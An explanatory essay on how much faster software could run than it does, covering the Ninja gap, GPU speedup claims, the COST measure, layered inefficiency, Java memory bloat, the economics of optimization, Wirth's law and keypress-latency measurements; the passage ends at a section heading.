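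The ceiling also depends on engineering choices. The pause between circuits takes up 91% of the 274 microseconds. It keeps the results reliable, and IBM's engineers had already shortened it from 1,000 microseconds to 250. Shortening it further would raise the ceiling, and therefore the headroom of unchanged software. To keep the output fixed, Wack requires the speed test to use the same device settings as a separate accuracy test, so that an operator can't raise the score by running the machine faster and less accurately.

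Users gained less than the test suggests. By November 2025, a physics simulation on the same machines ran 110 times faster, while the rate at which they ran layers had risen about 330-fold. The simulation includes work on ordinary computers that the test leaves out, and this work limits the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law predicts.

### The Ninja gap

In 2012, researchers at Intel measured how much slower conventional programs run than expert-tuned ones. They tested eleven computing tasks, including option pricing, sorting, image filtering and fluid simulation. For each task, they compared a straightforward C or C++ program, written without parallel hardware in mind, with a version they had tuned until it matched the best published results. They called the performance ratio between the two the Ninja gap, after the few "Ninja programmers" who can write such highly tuned code.

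The gap averaged 24x and reached 53x on a six-core chip, but averaged only 7x on an older two-core chip. Both averages are close to the number of cores times the four lanes in each core's vector unit, which is 24 for the newer chip and 8 for the older one. The plain programs left most of this parallel hardware idle, so their headroom grew with each chip generation even though their code had not changed.

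The researchers then closed most of the gap without expert code. They marked loops that could run in parallel and told the compiler which ones to vectorize, which brought the average down to about 3. The rest required changes to the programs themselves:

- **Data layout.** The option-pricing program kept all the data for one option together. Storing each kind of value in its own list instead, such as all the prices in a row, lets a vector unit load several at once. The gain from vector instructions in this program rose from 1.1-fold to 3-fold.
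- **Tiling.** This made programs 1.6 times faster on average, and up to 4.3 times for fluid and grid simulations.
- **Methods that suit vector units.** A different way of merging sorted lists performs more operations than the usual one, but the compiler can vectorize it, and it ran 2.3 times faster.

After these changes the average gap was 1.3. In the last item, the operation count went up but utilization rose by more, which shows that improving one part of the running-time formula can worsen the other.

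These results probably overstate the headroom of typical software. The researchers chose tasks with plenty of parallelism, which lose the most speed when a program doesn't use it. They also judged themselves that the changes took little effort, and they were experts who knew which changes to try. An ordinary programmer might need much longer to work out that a list of options should become several lists of numbers.

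### Hundredfold gains from graphics processors

Weak baselines can also make new hardware look better than it is. In the late 2000s, many researchers moved programs from ordinary processors to GPUs and reported speedups of 10 to 1,000 times. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010) checked such claims in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* by tuning 14 programs for both an Nvidia GPU and a four-core Intel processor. The GPU was 2.5 times faster on average. It was slower on two programs and more than ten times faster on only one, a collision-detection program that used the GPU's special graphics circuits.

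| Task | Earlier claim for GPUs | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid simulation | 114 | 5.0 |
| Option pricing by random sampling | 50 | 1.8 |
| Sparse matrix times a list of numbers | 50 | 1.9 |
| Fourier transform | 40 | 3.0 |
| Histogram | 40 | 1.8 |

The hardware limits alone were reason to doubt the earlier figures. The GPU had 4.7 times the memory bandwidth of the Intel chip and roughly three to six times its arithmetic speed. If a program runs near one of these limits on both chips, its speedup on the GPU should be close to the corresponding ratio. A 100-fold speedup more likely means that the program on the Intel chip was running far below that chip's limits. If fair tuning would have reduced the speedup to 2.5, the Intel program had a headroom of about 40.

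Lee and colleagues found that many of the earlier studies had compared optimized GPU code with unoptimized CPU code. Some had also compared a high-end GPU with a laptop chip. The blog post *Debunking the 100× GPU vs. CPU myth* (2010), a comment on the Intel paper, describes an attempt to reproduce one paper's results. The baseline turned out to use the plain reference version of a standard mathematical library, although the chip maker's own version was ten times faster.

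Everyone who wrote the paper worked for Intel, which had an obvious interest in the outcome. However, they favoured the GPU by leaving out the time for copying data to and from it, which can be considerable, so they describe their GPU results as an upper bound. Black-Schaffer, an academic outside Intel, called the study "quite honest" in lecture slides and put the GPU's realistic advantage at about threefold. The comparison applies to the chips of that time, and GPUs have since gained hardware for other kinds of work.

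### One laptop against 128 cores

The same mistake is easy to make with large clusters, because researchers often judge cluster software by how much faster it gets as they add machines. McSherry, Isard and Murray (2015), in *Scalability! But at what COST?*, compared published results for this kind of software with those of simple programs running on one laptop core. The data were two networks, one of 42 million Twitter accounts with 1.5 billion links and the other of 106 million British web pages with 3.7 billion. One task, PageRank, scores each page or account by the scores of those that link to it. The other finds connected components, groups whose members can all reach one another through links. The table gives the times in seconds.

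| System | Cores | PageRank, Twitter | PageRank, web | Components, Twitter | Components, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spark | 128 | 857 | 1,759 | 1,784 | 8,000 or more |
| Giraph | 128 | 596 | 1,235 | 200 | 8,000 or more |
| GraphX | 128 | 419 | 462 | 251 | 800 |
| GraphLab | 128 | 249 | 833 | 242 | 714 |
| Laptop, simplest program | 1 | 300 | 651 | 153 | 417 |
| Laptop, improved program | 1 | 110 | 256 | 15 | 30 |

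The simplest laptop program beat all four systems at finding components and most of them at PageRank. McSherry and colleagues improved the PageRank program by changing only the order in which it reads the links, so that more of its data is in the cache when needed. For components, they switched to a better algorithm, union-find, which goes through the links just once. The cluster systems repeatedly pass labels from each member of the network to its neighbours, which is easy to divide among machines but takes much more work.

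In processor time the difference is far larger. GraphLab's 128 cores spent about 31,000 core-seconds on the Twitter components, roughly 2,000 times as much as the laptop's 15. (A core-second is one core working for one second.)

McSherry and colleagues propose a measure called COST, the smallest configuration of a system that outperforms a good program on a single core. For PageRank on the Twitter data, the systems Naiad and GraphLab had COSTs of 16 and 512 cores. A third system, GraphX, was slower than the single-core program in every published configuration. COST corrects a flaw in measures of scaling, which can make a wasteful program look better than an efficient one. If a program does unnecessary work that divides easily among cores, adding cores speeds it up a lot. Removing that work makes the program faster on any number of cores, but the improvement from adding cores then looks smaller.

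McSherry and colleagues concede that the comparison is not always fair. A laptop often has faster cores and storage than a cluster machine, and both networks were small enough for one computer to handle. Clusters can keep running when a machine fails, and a company may already have its data on one. The improved PageRank time also leaves out the 179 seconds spent sorting the Twitter links. With sorting included, a single run takes 289 seconds, more than GraphLab's 249, though later runs on the same data don't need to repeat the sorting. But none of this explains a 16-fold difference on the same components task, where most of the gain came from the algorithm.

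The summary of a later talk, AI Council's *Scalability! But at What COST?*, extends the same complaint to other areas of data processing, where results that look like progress only recover performance that earlier systems had lost.

### Errors in timing

A baseline and a ceiling are useful only if they are timed accurately. In the matrix lecture, each time was the fastest of five runs, a common way to exclude delays from other activity on the machine. But repetition doesn't remove a delay that occurs in every run, as the slow first call to Intel's library did.

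Programs in languages with just-in-time compilation, such as Java, take longer to warm up, and they sometimes pause to free memory they no longer need. A one-second test can therefore give a very different result from a one-minute test. Wack's test of quantum computers starts timing only when the first results arrive, to measure the steady rate. This suits a machine that runs the same kind of job for hours. But when a small tool starts, does one thing and exits, the user has to wait through the slow start each time.

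The hardware also changes its behaviour during a test. Schardl notes that many Intel processors lower a core's clock frequency when it executes the widest vector instructions, which slows other instructions on that core too. Vectorizing one part of a program can therefore make another part slower, and a peak calculated from the normal clock frequency may be unattainable.

A program's measured speed can also depend on things unrelated to its logic. Changing the order in which its files are linked, or the length of its environment variables, moves code and data to different addresses. Items that used to fit in the cache together may then push each other out. The effect can be big enough to hide a small improvement or create a false one. Careful testers therefore restart the program many times, vary these settings, and report the range of results along with the average.

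Errors of this kind matter for a claimed gain of 5% or even 30%, but they can't account for a 24-fold gap. For a gap that large, a poorly chosen baseline is a much greater danger.

### How headroom varies across programs

None of these studies randomly sampled the software people use. They mostly cover numerical and data-processing tasks that someone had a reason to speed up, and even there headroom depends heavily on who wrote the baseline. Well-tuned libraries are often within a factor of two of a hardware limit. Plain C code for highly parallel tasks was typically 20 to 50 times slower than expert code on six cores. Loops in an interpreted language can be tens of thousands of times slower than a library, as in the matrix example, but few programmers would run such a job that way.

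Figures for single tasks also overstate what a whole program can gain. If an application spends 80% of its time on a calculation with a headroom of 24, Amdahl's law implies that using all of that headroom makes the application only 4.3 times faster. In other ways, the Intel researchers' gap understates the possible gain. They started from compiled code, so the gap excludes the slowdown from slower languages. They also mostly kept the original method, whereas a better algorithm made the components program another ten times faster.

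No comparable measurement exists for browsers, office programs and business systems, mainly because nobody has established a performance ceiling for them. Experts' speedups in public software repositories, covered in a later section, come closer to everyday code, but they too include only the improvements that someone found and thought worth making.

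## How inefficiency accumulates and why it is tolerated

The plain programs in Intel's tests were slow mainly because they left cores and vector units idle. Everyday software also performs many steps that its task doesn't need. These steps build up as programmers reuse code written for a different purpose, and they rarely come from one bad decision.

### Reduction

Leiserson and colleagues call this kind of reuse reduction. A programmer who has to solve problem B adapts code that already solves problem A. MIT CSAIL gives the example of a system that only has to understand a spoken "yes" or "no". Writing a recognizer for two words takes time, so the programmer takes an existing one that can distinguish thousands of words and makes it respond only to those two. This works, but the machine still runs the full large-vocabulary recognizer for a two-word task.

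The term "reduction" comes from theoretical computer science, where it means solving one problem by using another that already has a solution. Butler Lampson, who co-wrote the 2020 article, distinguishes good reductions from dangerous ones in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020). In a good reduction, the solved problem is much simpler than the new one. Encryption, for example, reduces keeping a mass of data secret to keeping a short key secret. In a dangerous reduction, such as the speech recognizer, the solved problem is at least about as complex as the new one. Lampson still considers this often good engineering because it saves so much coding, but he warns that "it's easy to lose track of how much is being wasted".

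Nick Mitchell of IBM and colleagues found an example in a stock-brokerage program written in Java. Converting one date from an incoming message into the program's own format took as many as 58 transformations. Eighteen of them came from a general routine for decimal numbers, which the program applied on every request to parts of the date that are always whole numbers.

### Twenty layers at 80%

Large systems stack many pieces of reused code. Lampson lists the layers under Gmail as they might have looked in 2020: a web framework, a database, a browser, an operating system and a virtual machine, all above the processor's own instructions. If each layer wastes a little, the total can be large. MIT CSAIL's example has twenty reductions, each 80% as efficient as a custom solution. Together they leave

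0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.0115

or about 1.2% of the efficiency of a fully custom program, which makes the stack about 87 times slower. CSAIL rounds this to 100, a figure that would require 79.4% per layer.

Lampson had already made a similar calculation in *Hints for Computer System Design* (1983). If six levels of abstraction each use 50% more resources than is reasonable, the service at the top uses more than ten times what it should (1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4).

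Both examples are hypothetical, and the result depends heavily on the numbers that go in.

| Efficiency of each layer | Slowdown with 10 layers | Slowdown with 20 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| 80% | 9.3 | 87 |
| 70% | 35 | 1,250 |

### Whether the losses multiply

The calculation also assumes that losses multiply, which they do if the waste in each layer consists of extra calls to the layer below. Suppose an application requests 25 records when it needs 20, and the database reads five disk blocks for every four required. The database then also reads blocks for the five unneeded records, so the overall efficiency is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

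Other losses add rather than multiply. A layer may check a request, convert it to another format and pass it on, which takes the same time whatever the other layers do. A layer with 80% efficiency adds overhead equal to a quarter of the useful work. If twenty layers each add that amount once, the total is 1 + 20 × 0.25 = 6 times the useful work, compared with about 87 times if the losses multiplied. Real systems mix both patterns. Many layers also handle only some of a program's work, so by Amdahl's law they slow the whole program less than their own efficiency suggests.

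A compiler can sometimes remove a layer. If it has access to both a routine and the code that calls it, it can merge the two and delete steps whose results are never used. But compilers usually cannot optimize the overhead away once the layers become deep and dynamic, according to *Analyzing Large-Scale Object-Oriented Software to Find, Remove, and Prevent Runtime Bloat*, a talk at Microsoft by Xu, who developed tools for finding waste in large Java programs. In dynamic code, which routine is called depends on what happens while the program runs, so the compiler has less information to optimize with.

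Combining two layers can also slow software more than multiplying their separate overheads would suggest. Lampson describes a commercial word processor in which documents contained named fields, such as "address" in a form letter. A programmer had written a routine that finds the nth field by reading the document from the start. Somebody then wrote a search by name, which calls this routine for field 1, field 2 and so on until the name matches. Each piece is reasonable alone, but in a document of 100,000 characters with 1,000 evenly spaced fields, a search for the last field reads about 50 million characters, 500 times as many as a single pass. If the document and the number of fields both double, the search takes four times as long, while a single pass takes only twice as long. No fixed percentage per layer can describe this loss, because it grows with the size of the document.

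The factor of 87 shows how quickly small losses could compound. It is not an estimate of the waste in any actual system, which has to be measured.

### Memory overhead in Java programs

Mitchell and Sevitsky (2007), in *The Causes of Bloat, The Limits of Health*, measured how much of a Java program's memory holds actual data. Their first example, a list containing one two-character string, took up 72 bytes in a typical Java system of the time.

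| Use | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Object headers, which Java needs to manage each object | 40 |
| Bookkeeping numbers, such as the text's length | 12 |
| Pointers from one object to another | 8 |
| Unused pointers | 8 |
| The two characters | 4 |

Only 4 of the 72 bytes, or 6%, hold the text the programmer wanted to store. The overhead wastes memory and also slows the program. A 32 KB level-1 cache has room for about 450 such structures, which together hold less than 2 KB of text, so the program has to fetch from slower memory more often.

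Mitchell and Sevitsky examined 19 real applications, including financial servers and collaboration software, each with between 50 megabytes and 2 gigabytes of live objects. A server for managing catalogs held 780 megabytes, of which 234 megabytes (30%) were data. The standard Java test programs they examined for comparison each used less than 10 megabytes.

Their most detailed case is the prototype of a planning program. Its largest structure stored about 148,000 links in a network, and only 6% of that structure's memory held data, while 74% went to the collections that organized the links. The developer had made two understandable choices:

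- To look up links, the program used a pair of values as a key. The developer stored each pair in a general-purpose list, because that made it possible to write a test case in one line. A small custom class would have cut the memory for the keys from 4.9 to 1.7 megabytes.
- For the links themselves, the developer chose Java's standard HashSet, which guarantees that nothing appears twice, and assumed that such a widely used class would be efficient. But HashSet is itself a reduction. It uses another class, HashMap, which stores a value with every key, although a set has no values to store. Each HashMap entry took more memory than the link it pointed to.

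One might expect overhead to matter less as the amount of data grows. Mitchell and Sevitsky show that it often doesn't. In one of their examples, a list has 16 bytes of fixed overhead, and each item takes 36 bytes, of which 4 are data. With n items, the share of data is

4n ÷ (36n + 16)

This is 8% for one item and never exceeds 11%, however long the list gets. For lists inside a list, where each item is a single byte in its own object, the limit is about 10%. Plain arrays of bytes, which can hold the same information, reach 98% if they are long enough.

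Programs also spend time managing this memory. In slides titled *Memory Bloat in the Real World*, Xu describes a database query that counts the rows in each group. Because the program used a standard Java hash table for the grouping, garbage collection (the automatic search for memory that a program no longer needs) took 47% of the running time. Eliminating it would make the query 1.9 times faster. In the Microsoft talk, Xu reports a larger gain for programs that rebuilt identical data structures on every pass through a loop. Building them once, before the loop, cut running time by up to 82.1%, making programs up to 5.6 times faster.

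In *Four Trends Leading to Java Runtime Bloat*, Mitchell, Schonberg and Sevitsky (2010) trace the problem to how programmers now assemble applications from a large supply of libraries and frameworks. They write that, as a result, a simple transaction can take a few hundred thousand calls to routines, and a server with a gigabyte of memory sometimes supports only a few hundred users.

These numbers don't describe the average program, because researchers who study bloat tend to examine programs that have a memory problem. Even among these programs, the results vary widely. In one, 70% of the memory held data. But the same kind of waste also turns up outside these studies. In Block's *18Mb of HashMap overhead*, a developer at the payments company describes looking through an Android app's memory for fun and finding a group of stylesheets that each took up about 1.5 megabytes. Fixing this cut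 the memory use of that part of the app by a factor of twelve.

### The data-center tax

Google's servers offer a broader view, because they run thousands of different programs. Kanev, Darago and colleagues (2015), in *Profiling a warehouse-scale computer*, measured where the processor time in these data centers goes. They found that support tasks common to many programs can take up nearly 30% of all cycles, and they named this share the "datacenter tax". As Zhou, Gogte and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing a Memory Allocator at Warehouse Scale*, define it, the tax includes:

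- **Serialization:** turning a data structure into a row of bytes that a program can send or store.
- **Remote procedure calls:** asking a program on another machine to do something.
- **Data movement:** copying data from one place in memory to another.
- **Memory allocation:** finding free memory when a program asks for it.
- **Compression and hashing:** shrinking data, and computing short codes from it for quick lookup.

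*#26 Profiling a warehouse-scale computer*, a set of reading notes by kevins981 (2022), puts the combined share at 22 to 27%, with memory allocation the largest item at just under 10%.

By Amdahl's law, removing a tax of 30% entirely would make the servers only 1.4 times faster. That is far below 87, but the two numbers measure different things. The tax includes a lot of necessary work, such as sending messages between the thousands of machines that run a search engine. It excludes waste inside the applications. If a program processes 25 records when it needs only 20, the time spent on the other five counts as application work. Google also has more reason than most companies to tune its software, so its share may not be typical.

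The study does clearly show that the time is spread thinly. The Computing Community Consortium (2015) notes in its summary that single workloads had no significant hotspots, meaning no small piece of code that took most of the time. Speeding up one routine in one program therefore gains little, while a faster memory allocator helps every program that uses it. The processors also completed fewer instructions per cycle than they do on standard tests, in part because they often had to wait for instructions. Programs with many layers contain a lot of code, and if that code doesn't fit in the cache, the processor has to fetch it from further away, just as it does with data.

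### Waste and the price of other goals

Some steps beyond the bare task are necessary. In the 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Fred Brooks divided the difficulty of writing software into essential and accidental complexity. Essential complexity comes from the problem. If users want a program to do 30 things, it has to do all 30, whatever tools are used to write it. Programmers can reduce accidental complexity because it comes from their tools and methods.

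Brooks was writing about programmers' effort, but his distinction between essential and accidental complexity also applies to machine time. A program runs some steps because the user's task requires them and others only because of how it was written. Reducing accidental complexity for the programmer can increase it for the machine, and vice versa. High-level languages, one of Brooks's examples of progress, free programmers from managing individual machine instructions but can add work for the machine, as the interpreter did in the Python matrix program.

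Many overheads buy something that users or programmers want:

| Overhead | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Checking that every access to a list stays within the list | Safety: a mistake can't silently overwrite other data |
| Garbage collection | Safety, and less work for the programmer |
| A virtual machine or interpreter | Portability: one program runs on many kinds of processor |
| Encrypting messages between servers | Security |
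| Rules for laying out text in hundreds of languages | A feature |
| A decimal routine that processes whole numbers | Nothing |
| Space for values in a set that has none | Nothing |

Only the last two rows are bloat in the strict sense. The overheads in the other rows can still use more resources than necessary. For instance, the developer of the planning program needed a guarantee against duplicates, but a set designed for that purpose could have provided it with less memory. The waste is the difference between the resources an overhead uses and the least needed to get the same benefit. *No Bit Left Behind* (Sartor, Hirzel and McKinley) describes the choice of languages like Java in these terms, as a tension between productivity and performance.

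The most efficient design can be hard to find, even for experts. Lampson compares the operating systems of two early personal computers from Xerox. The Alto's read files and managed memory with two separate mechanisms, which took about 1,400 lines of code and could run the disk at full speed. Its successor, Pilot, combined the two in a more general design that took about 11,000 lines, often needed two disk accesses instead of one, and could not run the disk at full speed. Lampson stresses that highly competent people built Pilot and that a good implementation was possible in principle, but difficult.

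Sometimes the inefficiency turns out to be too great to tolerate. Microsoft planned to write much of Windows Vista in C#, a garbage-collected language, largely for security. According to *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*, the designers of C# had prioritized people who write fairly light applications and don't worry much about running out of memory. Operating system developers have to worry about it constantly. Microsoft eventually rewrote that code in C++.

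The blog post *Some software bloat is OK* (2025) argues that much apparent waste is a trade-off of this kind. It gives the example of the Windows 11 calculator, which uses more than 30 megabytes of memory, while the whole of Windows 95 could run in 4 megabytes. It also notes that the game Super Mario Bros. took up about 31 kilobytes, less than a single 54-kilobyte image in the post. The second comparison is weaker evidence of waste than it seems, because the game assembles its scenery from a small set of repeated tiles, whereas an image format has to be able to store any picture. The extra space makes the format general, and a reduction uses general tools like this, often without needing the generality.

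Whether a feature is bloat also depends on the user. The programmer Joel Spolsky argued in 2001 that most people use only a fifth of a program's features, but each uses a different fifth. If so, nearly every user would lose something they need in a slimmed-down version, and its extra speed would not count towards the original program's headroom.

### Premature optimization

Even pure waste may not be worth removing. Programmers often justify leaving it in place by quoting the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote in 1974 that "premature optimization is the root of all evil". *The death of optimizing compilers* (Bernstein, 2015) quotes more of his argument. Knuth complains that programmers spend a great deal of time on the speed of code that hardly affects the running time, and that their changes make programs harder to debug and maintain. He concludes that they should forget about small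 efficiencies about 97% of the time.

Knuth adds that programmers should not pass up their chances in the "critical 3%". Lubomír Bulej quotes this sentence in the *Report from GI-Dagstuhl Seminar 16394* (2017). Bulej also quotes Knuth's remark, from the same paper, that established engineering fields never treat an easy 12% improvement as marginal.

Amdahl's law shows why the 3% of the code matters so much. If it takes up half the running time, making it ten times faster speeds up the whole program by a factor of 1.8. To get the same gain from the other half, a programmer would have to rewrite the remaining 97%, or 32 times as much code.

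It is hard to find the right 3%. Lampson reports that 80% of the time is normally spent in 20% of the code, but that people usually can't identify that 20% by intuition. The developers of Interlisp-D used good measuring tools to make the system ten times faster. Lampson later advised designing a program first, then writing and debugging it, then measuring it, and only then optimizing it, if at all. *Hints and Principles* also quotes two rules from the software engineer Michael Jackson: "Don't do it", and, for experts only, "Don't do it yet".

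This advice works best if a program has hotspots. Google's workloads mostly don't, and a programmer who waits to measure them may find many small inefficiencies and no critical 3%. Bulej makes the related point that performance in large systems is no longer a local matter. Fixing a problem often means changing the design at several levels, which is much harder once the system exists. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Lampson also recommends roughly estimating at the design stage how much time, bandwidth and storage an idea will need, and dropping the idea if even an optimistic estimate is too high. Detailed tuning can wait, but a choice of language or data format is hard to reverse.

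### A break-even calculation

Whether an optimization pays depends mostly on how many machines run the program. If the only benefit is a lower bill for servers, then

payback time = cost of the work ÷ (yearly cost per server × number of servers × share of server time saved)

Suppose a programmer costs $3,000 a week, a server costs $3,000 a year to own and run, and four weeks of work reduce the program's processor time by 20%. These are round numbers for illustration, not market prices.

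| | One server | 100,000 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of servers | $3,000 | $300 million |
| Yearly saving | $600 | $60 million |
| Payback time for $12,000 of work | 20 years | under 2 hours |
| Payback time for $12 million of work | 20,000 years | about 10 weeks |

On one server, the optimization is a bad investment, so it is rational to leave the code slow. The company may not save the $600, because it can't give back a fifth of a machine. If the faster code is also harder to maintain, as Knuth warned, and takes one extra week of work a year, the company spends $3,000 a year to save $600 and never recovers the cost of the optimization.

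On 100,000 servers, the same four weeks of work would pay for itself within a morning. The company could spend a thousand times as much and still come out ahead within a quarter. Even a 0.004% improvement would recover the $12,000 in a year. Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the 2020 article, told MIT CSAIL that small software improvements can bring large financial returns at Google and Amazon.

With these numbers, the work pays for itself within a year on 20 servers or more. But a company usually doesn't know in advance how much faster a program will get. CSAIL notes that the benefits may become clear only after a lot of engineering time. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, the threshold rises to 200 servers. The threshold falls if hardware becomes more expensive, as memory did in 2026, or if AI systems make optimization cheaper.

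A library can run on far more machines than any one program that uses it, so Lampson thinks it is worth a lot of work to make a widely used interface fast, if it is already known to be important. For example, many programmers get efficient code for their heaviest calculations from libraries such as Intel's matrix library, without optimizing anything themselves.

### Time to market

Wages are often the smaller part of the cost of optimization. If a new product would earn $100,000 a month, releasing it a month late to make it faster costs far more than the $12,000 in wages, and it gives competitors a month to win customers. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* lists being "timely" among a system's main goals and describes timeliness as much more important now than in the 1980s. Companies can now rent servers within minutes and customers already have phones, so customers can start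 using software as soon as it is ready.

One of Lampson's examples is a large online retailer whose website consists of hundreds of modules. Each module has a small team that fully controls it and can change it at any time, and any module can call any other over the company's network. Some of these calls fail or arrive late, so customers occasionally see incomplete pages. The retailer accepts this because it can add features quickly, and only the page with the order button has to be right. Google's researchers count calls like these as part of the data-center tax. They use processor time, but this arrangement lets the retailer's teams work without waiting for each other.

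### Who bears the delay

The break-even calculation applies to a company that runs its own software. A vendor whose program runs on customers' machines would pay for the optimization but save nothing on servers. When the program is slow, the customers wait longer, their batteries drain faster, and they sometimes buy a new computer.

Slow software can cost its users far more than a fix would cost the vendor. Suppose a program makes each of its million users wait one unnecessary second, ten times a day, on 250 days a year. Each user loses about 42 minutes a year, which hardly anyone would notice, but together they lose about 694,000 hours. At $20 an hour, that time is worth about $14 million, while the four weeks of work needed to fix the delay would cost $12,000. Even at $1 an hour, the time saved would be worth more than 50 times the cost of the fix. Yet the vendor gains nothing from the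 fix unless the delay affects sales.

Competition should correct this to some extent, since customers can switch to a faster product. It works less well when speed is hard to judge before buying, when an employer chooses its staff's software, or when switching means converting years of files. But users also benefit when a vendor spends the four weeks on a new feature or a bug instead of speed, and many might prefer that. Waiting a second also does not always mean losing a second of work. The calculation shows that a vendor's incentive can be far too weak, but not how often this happens.

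The same split exists within the software industry. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* puts the cost of a truly reusable component at several times that of a module for one system, and notes that there is usually no business model to pay for it. The component's developer bears that cost, while most of the benefit goes to other people's programs. Mitchell and colleagues report that many programmers believe higher productivity always outweighs the loss in performance. But the programmer who saves a week by choosing a convenient framework is often not the person who pays for the servers. In the cases Mitchell and colleagues describe, the companies running the finished systems faced higher power consumption, missed deadlines and servers that could handle far fewer users than planned.

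## Wirth's law: does software absorb hardware gains?

Slow programs mostly hurt users rather than vendors, so vendors could let software demand more computing power until it had used up every improvement in hardware. According to Wirth's law, the outcome is even worse, because software gets slower more quickly than hardware gets faster. The law began as a remark in the preface to a manual, though programmers often quote it as a fact.

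### The saying and its variants

In 1991 the computer scientist Martin Reiser published a guide to Oberon, a small operating system. In the preface he mentioned the hope that better hardware would cure all software ills, but objected that software "manages to outgrow hardware in size and sluggishness". Niklaus Wirth, who had helped create Oberon, credited Reiser with the idea in a 1995 article, "A Plea for Lean Software", but it became known as Wirth's law. Wirth argued that people tolerated ever larger programs because hardware was improving quickly and customers could not tell essential features from ones that were merely nice to have. Oberon was meant to show that a system could be convenient while using a fraction of the usual memory and processor power.

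A joke from computing conferences of the 1990s makes a similar point: "What Andy giveth, Bill taketh away." Andy is Andrew Grove, then head of Intel, and Bill is Bill Gates of Microsoft. Grove himself complained of nearly the opposite, that Microsoft was too slow to write software that made full use of Intel's chips.

The computer scientist David May proposed that software efficiency halves every 18 months, which cancels out Moore's law. Schirmer (2018), in *Parallel Architecture Hardware and General Purpose Operating System Co-design*, agrees with this claim, known as May's law, but concedes that it is "not quantitatively proven".

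These versions differ in how much of the hardware gain they think software takes. Suppose hardware becomes h times faster, while a newer program would take s times as long as the old one on the same machine. Then

new running time = old running time × s ÷ h

The table shows what this means when hardware becomes 16 times faster.

| Case | s | Running time of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Software stays the same | 1 | 16 times shorter |
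| Software takes two of the four doublings | 4 | 4 times shorter |
| "Andy and Bill", May's law | 16 | Unchanged |
| Wirth's law | More than 16 | Longer |

May's law, that software efficiency halves every 18 months, cannot have held literally after 2004. At that rate, programs would have become about 100 times less efficient in ten years, while Fuller and Millett expected single-core speed only to double each decade from then on. A task that took one second on one core in 2004 would have taken about 50 seconds in 2014, and users would have noticed.

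The sayings also conflate three claims: that everyday tasks take longer than they used to, that software uses up much of each hardware gain, and that cheap hardware causes wasteful software. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others.

### From keypress to screen

Typing a single character has hardly changed as a task since the 1970s. In *Computer latency* (2017), the programmer Dan Luu used a high-speed camera to time it on old and new machines, from when the key began to move until the screen had finished showing the character. Luu typed into each system's standard terminal, a plain window for text commands, with the default settings. The table gives some of Luu's results, rounded to 10 milliseconds.

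| Computer | Year | Clock speed | Delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple IIe | 1983 | 1 MHz | 30 |
| Commodore PET 4016 | 1977 | 1 MHz | 60 |
| Symbolics 3620 | 1986 | 5 MHz | 300 |
| NeXTcube | 1988 | 25 MHz | 150 |
| iMac G4, Mac OS 9 | 2002 | 800 MHz | 70 |
| iMac G4, Mac OS X | 2002 | 800 MHz | 120 |
| Custom gaming PC, 165 Hz screen | 2014 | 3,500 MHz | 50 |
| MacBook Pro | 2014 | 2,600 MHz | 100 |
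| PowerSpec G405, Linux | 2017 | 4,200 MHz | 170 |
| PowerSpec G405, Windows | 2017 | 4,200 MHz | 200 |

The Apple IIe was the quickest machine. The PowerSpec running Windows took nearly seven times as long, although its clock is 4,200 times faster and no processor sold before October 2017 had better single-core performance. The difference is large enough to matter. Ink & Switch, a research lab, suggests 70 milliseconds as a rough benchmark for typing because people start to notice a delay after tapping a touchscreen at about that point.

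However, some old computers were slow too. A NeXTcube was 50 milliseconds slower than a 2014 MacBook Pro. Luu tested whatever machines were at hand, so the results don't show how the average computer changed over time. On phones and tablets, where Luu timed scrolling in the browser, responsiveness didn't clearly decline. An iPhone 3GS from 2009 took 70 milliseconds and an iPhone X from 2017 took 80, while a Palm Pilot from 1996 took 490.

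### Where the milliseconds go

Much of the added delay has little to do with heavy computation, and some of it isn't in the computer at all. In *Keyboard latency*, Luu tested 21 modern keyboards and found delays between 15 and 60 milliseconds. The median was 30, as much as the Apple IIe needs for the whole job. One reason is that a keyboard has to check its keys repeatedly to find out whether someone has pressed one. The Apple IIe's does this 556 times a second, but many modern ones manage only 100 to 200. (Luu added in 2022 that some makers had since brought out faster keyboards.)

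Screens also add to the delay. The PowerSpec's built-in graphics could drive Luu's screen at only 30 images per second. With a cheap graphics card and 60 images per second, the PowerSpec's delay under Linux fell from 170 to 90 milliseconds.

Software makes a slow screen worse by keeping finished images in a queue. Luu ran the gaming PC at several refresh rates and found a delay of 140 milliseconds at 24 images per second and 50 at 165. If each keypress only had to wait for the next image, the average wait would be half the time between images, which is 20.8 milliseconds at the slow rate and 3.0 at the fast one. That accounts for 18 of the 90 milliseconds saved. To explain the other 72, Luu calculates how many images must be waiting in the queue:

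(90 − 18) ÷ (41.7 − 6.1) ≈ 2

where 41.7 and 6.1 are the milliseconds that each image stays on the screen. A new character therefore waits 2.5 image times on average, half of one for the next refresh and two in the queue. Subtracting this from the 140 milliseconds leaves about 36 for everything else. The same calculation predicts 77 milliseconds at 60 images per second and 57 at 120, and Luu measured 80 and 60.

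Inside the machine, a keypress or touch also passes through several programs. Andy Matuschak, a former Apple engineer whom Luu quotes, describes the route on an iPhone. The core of the operating system hands the event to one program, which routes it to the right app. The app determines what to draw and passes this to another program, which sends it to the graphics processor. The event may have to wait at each handoff while the processor does something else. The computation itself takes only a few milliseconds. On the Apple IIe, one simple program reads the key and writes the character directly to the display memory.

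Luu's measurements are good evidence that a common task has become slower on many computers, but much weaker evidence that software has used up the gains in processor speed, because a faster processor does little to shorten these waits. The iMac G4 measurements come closest to isolating the effect of software, since the keyboard, screen and processor stayed the same. Switching from Mac OS 9 to Mac OS X added 50 milliseconds to the wait.

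### Opening programs and running office software

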